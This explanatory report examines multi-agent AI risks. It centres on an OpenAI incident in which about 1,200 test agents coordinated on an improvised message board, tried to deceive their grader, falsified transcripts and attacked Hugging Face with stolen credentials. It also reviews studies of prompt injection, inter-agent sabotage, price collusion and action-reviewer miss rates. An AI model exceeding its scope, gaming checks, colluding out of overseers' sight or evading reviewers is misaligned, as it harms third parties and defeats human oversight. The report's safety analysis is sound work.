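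Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the attack came from new runs that OpenAI launched in July. OpenAI had a better opportunity during the pause after the outage, when staff had already stopped the tests and people in the company knew about the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the break-in. Keeping ExploitGym paused until someone had put those facts together would have prevented the July runs from reaching Hugging Face.

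The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have". In late August, the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

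## How 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the July message board went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents met through the shared package server, without any person organising them. The server did not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent searching it for a way around its task could see traces of other agents' work.

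### From one request to 1,200 agents

The main board began with an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841. It had to retrieve a flag through one specified flaw, but the target program discarded everything the flaw produced, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. After hours of work, the agent concluded its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents on the server and reasoned that some might have the same or a related task. Late on 8 July, it posted a short request for ideas.

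Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, so growth had slowed. It picked up again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and many of them found the board. By the end of 13 July, about five days after the first request, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The first request was so terse that a person would have struggled to understand it. But METR often saw agents understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. PHASEONE10841 didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere on the server about five hours earlier. If it had never posted, another agent would probably have started something similar.

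A little over half of the messages shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. In the early hours, many agents were helping each other solve their tasks properly, although OpenAI had not allowed even this collaboration. By 10 July, most messages were about deceiving the strict grader that the agents wrongly expected.

### Coordinators, owners and recruiters

About ten hours after the first request, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so OpenAI allowed it to work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over the research, which could now continue after the run that started it had ended.

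The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It wrote that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are rough because METR combined two ways of counting assignments.

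Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. METR sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator was influential, but other agents sent about nine in ten assignments.

The coordinator put some agents in charge of whole projects and made others recruiters, who persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to run risky experiments. During the attack on Hugging Face, new coordinators assigned agents separate "lanes" to specialise in. OpenAI reports that agents also offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere, though METR found few explicit trades.

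The agents needed rules for the files and systems they shared. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" had charge of a particular item. In one case, a team had prepared a doctored test program in order to cheat, and only the program's owner was supposed to upload it. The program disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate took sensible precautions before replacing it. It tested its own copy, checked how long the team had waited in an earlier emergency, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it uploaded the copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

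Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list had grown too long to use easily. It told others how to write to its mailbox, and the practice spread as agents saw mailboxes and set up their own.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Readers could use a signature to check that a message came from the agent that had published the key, but not whether that agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

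### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent gave up the rest of its run. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally learns nothing about how the grader works. With a message board, an agent could submit early and arrange for information about the grading to reach the others. METR thinks a lone agent could not have done this, however long it ran.

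Other experiments could disable the agent's own machine. On 9 July, one agent agreed to run one and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within minutes, other agents were warning the board not to repeat it.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, which made them easier to recruit. They had seen their flag without earning it and expected the grader to reject anything they submitted afterwards, so they called themselves "poisoned". One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to disable its own target program as an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that going ahead was the fair thing to do. It apparently agreed, though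 METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

METR describes such decisions as altruism towards peers. The sacrifice looked small to a poisoned agent, and one wrote that its utility might already be "near zero". It was mistaken, because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, so poisoned agents that gave up their runs may have lost passing scores.

Some agents put their own task first. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the grader prepared to try it, then decided the risk to its own score was too high. It removed its preparations minutes before submitting, although several others had already acted on its idea.

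### Conflicts, false theories and a 40-second veto

During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to make a flag look legitimately earned. They made progress that a single agent probably could not have made, but METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It is also unclear whether they would have succeeded with more time. When a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, the group lost all eleven agents that METR had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack.

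Agents also got in each other's way. One complained that another was blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and ignoring its requests to pause. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared files despite its order to hold and, in METR's paraphrase, blamed someone "reckless or malign".

The veto system depended on agents giving each other time to object. One agent proposed a high-stakes action and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. No agent answered, and it went ahead. An agent running a long command might not have seen the message in time, so the lack of a reply didn't show that the other agents agreed.

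The agents were often overconfident about things they could not observe directly. Their machines occasionally reset, and they hoped to use a reset to load the doctored programs. An early theory was that memory errors caused the resets, until agents reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory. Another agent said the resets were periodic and predicted the next one, which did not happen when expected. Agents later rushed an experiment because they believed another false prediction.

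Agents used the board to correct some of these mistakes. They reported counterexamples to the theories and eventually built an automatic log of reset times. But false beliefs could spread as easily as true ones, and the most damaging one, that the grader would check how agents had obtained their flags, persisted throughout.

### Why agents joined the attack

METR's rough analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour also counted secondary reasons, so one agent can appear in several rows.

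| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The table suggests that agents joined mainly because they thought the attack might help them pass their test. Only about a fifth gave helping others as a reason, which is surprising given how much METR found agents doing for each other. The two findings are compatible because an agent with an impossible task could benefit from a general cheat no matter who discovered it. But altruism better explains why some agents gave up their own runs than why agents rushed to join.

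OpenAI's agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. In the UK AISI incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 had described a real person as part of an exercise.

Orders from other agents could override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's servers.

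The board could also restrain its members. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email was the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and later helped start the attack. It objected to deceiving a person by email but not to breaking into a company's servers.

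One of the few agents that refused to take part wrote that the activity was clearly unethical. Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

### Telling a human

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none of them tried to.

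The agents' reasons for not reporting suggest a guardrail. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. Developers could give every agent a simple way to contact a person and state in its instructions that reporting other agents' misconduct is part of its job. This might not be enough, because the agents that saw no way to report did not look for one. A person would also have to read the reports and be able to stop the test.

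Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One saw a private key in a log and asked the other agents to contain it urgently. OpenAI reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This may have protected someone's data, but, like the transfer, it was unauthorised.

### How far METR's evidence goes

METR's counts are more reliable than its findings about motives. The investigators had the transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They could attribute 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their dataset, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but it could have missed more skilful forgeries.

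Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read all this material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. For example, one described a malicious code submission without making clear that its harmless-looking description was deceptive.

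GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of it lying in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected one. The investigators spot-checked its work, but even they found some messages on the board hard to interpret. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects, when it was part of an agent's name.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR worked almost entirely with material from 7 July onwards. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. In the UK case, Järviniemi and colleagues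 could change what Mythos 5 had been told and see whether it still attacked, whereas METR could only read the reasons agents had written down and could not test whether changing those reasons would have changed the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits weighing the risk that a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. On the other hand, OpenAI twice invited the team back and provided much more data. The transcripts available during the first two visits contained only about 30% of the agents' activity.

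### Did approved teamwork lead to unapproved teamwork?

The main explanation of why the agents communicated comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI trains its frontier models to use an approved collaboration tool that lets a model launch a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. Working together is useful in that setting, and OpenAI believes that its models carried the habit over to situations where nobody had given them the tool.

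OpenAI found rare examples of this during training. One agent would leave a note on a shared service, often as a reminder to itself or to test the service. Others would find the note, infer that other agents were present and start using the service to collaborate. A researcher told METR that training in teamwork might also explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions.

The explanation is plausible, but two others fit much of the same evidence. The internal model had trained while agents could use the earlier message board, so it may have learned that looking for such boards helps. Alternatively, any sufficiently capable agent may think of asking for help when it is stuck and can see others nearby. The agent that left the first note in May had written that the idea would "likely" not work, which sounds more like a speculative attempt than a trained habit.

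OpenAI's measurements do not establish which explanation is right, and more than one could be partly right. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed flat during training, which suggests that the tendency already existed when the measurements began, as both generalisation from earlier training and ability alone would predict. Serious cases rose sharply, which looks more like the effect of rewards during the run.

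A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train four copies of the same model, one for each combination of having or lacking the approved tool and having or lacking improvised channels that help agents earn rewards. They would then give each copy impossible tasks in a closed simulation where agents share a service but have no approved way to communicate, and count how often agents leave notes or answer them. In its simplest form, each explanation predicts a different pattern of unauthorised communication.

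| Training | If approved teamwork generalises | If rewards for improvised channels are the cause | If ability alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Rare | Rare | Common |
| Approved tool only | Common | Rare | Common |
| Improvised channels only | Rare | Common | Common |
| Both | Common | Common | Common |

The second and third rows matter most because the first two explanations predict opposite results there. The experiment would need a model capable enough to find and use a hidden channel. Otherwise, all four copies might score low for lack of skill. OpenAI could also check saved versions of its existing models. If improvised messages became more common soon after training with the approved tool began, and before any agent had earned a reward through an improvised channel, that would support OpenAI's account.

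The answer affects which guardrail to use. If the agents worked together because training rewarded improvised channels, developers can close those channels during training and stop rewarding their use. If ability alone is enough to explain it, capable agents from any developer may do the same, and reliable isolation becomes much more important. If the habit of approved teamwork generalised to this setting, models need to learn whom they may work with and through which channels. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

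Developers are unlikely to want agents that avoid teamwork altogether. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, because collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. His company hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. An agent that learned to avoid every message board would be useless there, so agents have to learn which boards the people responsible for them have approved.

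## Why groups of agents are hard to predict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways a group of agents can fail. In collusion, agents cooperate where nobody wants them to, as they did on OpenAI's message board. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other.

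To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Their example of conflict is GovSim, a test in which models share a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs. Their example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, where automatic pricing software raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such software can learn that high prices are profitable without anyone programming it to collude.

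Hammond and colleagues expect agents to miscoordinate less as they get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable.

A group can also cause harm even when every agent stays within its authorised scope. Both driving models followed the rule they had learned, and neither was rogue. Guardrails that keep each agent within its scope may therefore not be enough to prevent harm by a group.

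### How trouble passes from one agent to another

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program also used in the Meta inbox and MJ Rathbun cases.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group chat. Ash kept a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it and later added invented holidays with instructions for each. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. This was prompt injection, so Ash was not rogue under the first section's definition. But Ash also shared the link with another agent without being told to, which could have let the researcher influence that agent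 too.

Agents also passed useful knowledge to each other. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers on a machine with a different setup. When a researcher separately asked both agents to move a file, Mira complied and Doug refused. When the two later discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher was probing them, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests.

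In another case, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the email, and one praised the "good redundancy" of their separate judgements. But both had made the mistake of relying on the Discord account that the email described as stolen, so the second agent added little protection.

Some problems arose without any deception. A researcher asked Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other's messages. The agents continued for at least nine days and began designing a coordination protocol nobody had asked for. In an earlier exchange, Flux had mistaken its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and started posting its source code publicly to compare the two.

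Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The agents resisted some attacks, including several attempts to make one of them broadcast malicious instructions to others. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weaker evidence about groups that run unattended.

### Small habits in a large market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups in *Magentic Marketplace*. Their simulated market, built at Microsoft, had up to 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses such as restaurants. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. The researchers knew what each customer needed and what each business charged, so they could compare every purchase with the best one available.

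When the search tool returned only the best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with a realistic search, and worse still when it returned more options. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

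Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers estimate that replying first typically gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If one customer's agent has this habit, that customer might get a slightly worse meal. But when every customer's agent has it, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from improving its food or cutting its prices. This effect on competition appears only in a market, even though the habit itself is visible in a single agent. These were 2025 models, so the size of the bias may have changed.

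Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar conformity in newer models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a system. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all began sending requests many times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

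### Sabotage and price-fixing

Anthropic also created a conflict by asking three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. This was rogue behaviour as well as conflict, because nobody had asked for sabotage and an agent could have stopped to ask a person which language to use.

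How the conflicts ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5's agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% figure somewhat overstates how peaceful Mythos 5's agents were, because they sometimes locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, they ended the fighting with a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had set, even though the choice of language belonged to the users.

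In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

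In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. One task was to help a bank earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most profitable strategy as predatory and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team using the same model proposed targeting customers in poor areas with loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

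Teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent across all 12 tasks. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, completed them without considering the whole plan. Some ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The single agent had to look at the entire problem, so it noticed what was wrong. The difference was much smaller with Opus 4.5, so teams don't necessarily behave worse. But a good result for a single agent doesn't guarantee that a team will behave well.

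People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. This was misuse, but it worked because no single task revealed the campaign's purpose.

Even when agents never interact, large numbers make rare behaviour likely. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a forbidden route to its goal, which is rare enough for most tests to miss. If n agents act independently and each finds the route with probability p, the chance that at least one finds it is

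1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 1/10,000. Its last column assumes that one agent's discovery reaches all the others and that they all use it.

| Agents | Chance that at least one finds the route | Average number using it without sharing | Average number using it with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 11% | 0.12 | about 136 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | about 6,300 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 | about 49,700 |

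Sharing doesn't change the chance that someone finds the route, but it greatly increases how many agents can use it. The last column is an upper limit, because some agents will refuse or never see the message. On OpenAI's board, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack.

Copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same training and often similar instructions. If 10,000 copies always acted alike, there would be a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them found the route, and otherwise none would. The average number of violations would still be one, but the chance of any incident would fall from 63% to 0.01%, and an incident would involve every agent. Real groups fall between full independence and identical behaviour. For a given p, similarity between agents therefore tends to make incidents rarer but larger. A shared problem, such as an impossible task, can also raise p for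 all the agents at once.

Groups of agents are also hard to predict because their members can interact. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 719,400 for 1,200 agents, and doubling the group's size roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Not all of them will interact, but no developer could test every pair.

### Predicting a large group from a small one

If the agents are copies of one model, testing a few pairs may be enough to predict how larger groups of them behave. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) examined this in *More than Independent* with a game for 2 to 128 copies. Every copy takes the same four-question quiz and has private notes containing two of the answers. The answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. The prompt forbids the copies from sharing answers or using each other's.

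The copies can all write on the same wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy has to guess the exact title of another copy's page to read it. The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it.

Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of cases with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Copies of a model tend to choose similar titles, so when more copies have an answer, one of them is more likely to have posted it where another will look. By assuming that copies act independently, the researchers could predict the rate in groups of up to 16 from a model's behaviour in pairs, with a median error of 2 percentage points.

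The predictions were less accurate for larger groups, missing by a median of 7 points with 64 and 128 copies. Most models colluded more than predicted because the copies also responded to what others had written. For example, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B posted answers more often after reading a longer page, and a separate experiment confirmed that the page caused the change.

The choice of model mattered even more than the size of the group. With 128 copies, the collusion rate ranged from 13% to 93% depending on the model, and more capable models did not necessarily collude more. In a comparison of 14 models with 16 copies each, the rule against sharing reduced collusion in eight of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of cases without the rule and never with it. Gemma 3 27B broke the rule in 73% of cases.

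This is better evidence about group size than any of the incidents, because the researchers could change the number of copies and keep everything else the same. But a short quiz is much simpler than the work people give to agents, and the five models tested at every group size were fairly small.

Wang and colleagues tested a setup closer to the OpenAI incident, with 70 agents running in separate containers on an offline network. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Half of them couldn't finish their task because another agent had the key they needed. The agents learned about a shared message board from a single line in a configuration file. The first request for a key appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started. Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 posted requests and all read other agents' posts. Agents evidently don't need to be very capable to coordinate once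 they know about a board, though OpenAI's agents had the harder task of finding a channel themselves.

### The case against alarm

Groups of agents often coordinate badly, which is a reason to doubt they could carry out an elaborate plan. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were poor. Agents running older models proposed hundreds of changes that often clashed, and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mostly by having each agent work on its own files.

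Working together did not clearly make agents better at finding security flaws. A group of 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, but the group used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the areas both searched, they found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text. Anderson replies that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination, partly because attackers can do more before defenders respond.

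Poor coordination is a weak safeguard because it can itself cause trouble, as it did with the agents that flooded the job system and the copies that sabotaged each other. Newer models are also getting better at coordinating. In one Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to combine facts that only some of them knew. With most models, the groups chose the best option in 17% to 36% of cases, but with Mythos 5 they did so in about 85%.

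A better argument against alarm is that many group failures follow patterns, so developers can test for them. Agents repeatedly matched prices and favoured first offers, and Tan and colleagues could predict how groups of 16 would behave from how pairs behaved. Anderson also cites a study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to mitigate at present, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. So "unpredictable" is too strong for a modest number of identical agents doing a familiar task. It fits better when tens of thousands of agents run at once, as in OpenAI's July tests, or when agents find a channel that the test designers did not consider.

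Closing shared channels would also remove much of the problem. OpenAI's agents could not have built their board on a server that kept each agent's files private. But sellers in a market have to see prices, and programmers have to share code. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls focusing only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. Closing channels is still worthwhile wherever agents don't need to communicate.

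### Guardrails for groups

Developers can separate shared services by giving each run its own copy, or by letting agents read from a common service but not leave anything there for others to find. This is the most dependable way to stop agents sharing discoveries, because an agent can't act on a message it never receives. But the separation has to be thorough. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July but left it shared, and agents had a new message board within days. In the UK test, agents left messages for later agents in public code repositories, so separating internal services would not have been enough to stop them.

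Verified identities help when agents need to communicate. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed in the original channel, because the researcher's permanent account ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory and configuration files on the impostor's orders. Checking the ID in every channel would have stopped that impostor, though this is evidence from a single case. A message can also be harmful when its sender is genuine, as when Ash passed on the corrupted constitution. Verification is harder when agents belong to different organisations, a situation that *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses for the Australian government.

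The evidence for OpenAI's plan to train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions is mixed. Anthropic tested whether models could use contradictions between four informants' reports to work out which informant was lying. Newer models did better, so agents can become less gullible. But more suspicious agents might also ignore an agent that is right when all the others are wrong, which would make it even harder for a group to combine facts that only some of its members know.

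Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in a business simulation. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and other training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Developers should therefore check how a more suspicious agent treats honest partners.

Tests with many agents have the best experimental support, at least as a way to find problems. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents made choices that single agents rejected, and Tan and colleagues found effects in large groups that they did not see in pairs. Anderson notes that developers' safety reports on new models contain almost no such tests. The simulation proposed in the previous section could serve as such a test if developers ran it with several group sizes.

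Developers could also mix models to reduce collusion. Tan and colleagues found that groups combining Gemma 3 27B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B colluded less than the average for the two models alone, weighted by each model's share of the group. Copies of each model chose titles that the other model was less likely to guess. But agents with different habits can also fail to cooperate when people want them to, as the driving experiment shows.

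A group-wide limit would count requests, messages or spending across all the agents and stop them all when the total reached a threshold. Limits on individual agents can't do this, because 10,000 agents that each make 100 permitted requests still send the system a million. None of these experiments tested a group-wide halt, so the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the attack on Hugging Face ended when a large share of the agents stopped at once, and UK AISI ended its incident by stopping every run.

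A mechanism for halting a group of agents should not depend on their cooperation. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that individually accept correction can form a group that doesn't. A false alarm would interrupt thousands of legitimate runs, so operators may set the threshold for triggering a halt too high or hesitate to use it.

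## Checking an agent's actions before and after they happen

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often checks raise false alarms in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which run commands on a developer's computer. Both products originally relied on users to approve risky actions. In 2026, both companies began to hand most of those decisions to a second model, the action reviewer. Anthropic calls its version "auto mode" and OpenAI calls its version "auto-review".

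### The path of one risky action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident much like the one at PocketOS. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such an agent could find one and use it to send a deletion request to an outside storage service.

The request first has to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and the operating system usually confines it to the current project. The agent might still be able to read the credential, but it can't contact the storage service without asking to run the command outside the sandbox. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected internet destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

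Next, the software checks its permission rules, which list actions it can allow without further review. Claude Code lets agents read and search files. In auto mode, it also lets them edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Users can add their own rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad rules like this one.

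No rule covers the deletion, so it goes to the reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes the tool output to guard against prompt injection. A fast first pass clears or flags each action, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged ones. The reviewer's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user asked for neither the search nor the deletion, so the reviewer should block both.

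The blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or shuts down if it is running unattended.

If the reviewer wrongly approves the deletion, only the log and the monitor remain as checks. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI keeps detailed logs of what Codex does. The data may be gone by the time a monitor raises an alarm, but the alarm can still end a run that would otherwise have continued for hours.

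### Approval fatigue

Asking a person about every risky action may not be safer than asking a model, because people approve almost every request. Users were approving 93% of requests when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. This doesn't prove they were careless, because most requests are harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans contain more to disagree with.

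To test people's attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not run. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

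The testers worked in a test environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so the 13.6% may understate how careful a developer would be with a live database. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as well, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Wang and colleagues' finding that agents caused no harm when a user had to confirm the action therefore depends on the user reading the request.

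Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

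A reviewer can also save human attention for the few cases that need it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found an acceptable alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

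### A million actions, 100 of them harmful

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates, the reviewer catches 83 harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. The share of alarms that are real is

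83 / (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2%

The reviewer correctly clears 99.6% of harmless actions, but 49 out of 50 of its alarms are false because there are nearly 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. Anthropic's figures for the fast first pass alone show what the slower pass adds.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
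| Both passes | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

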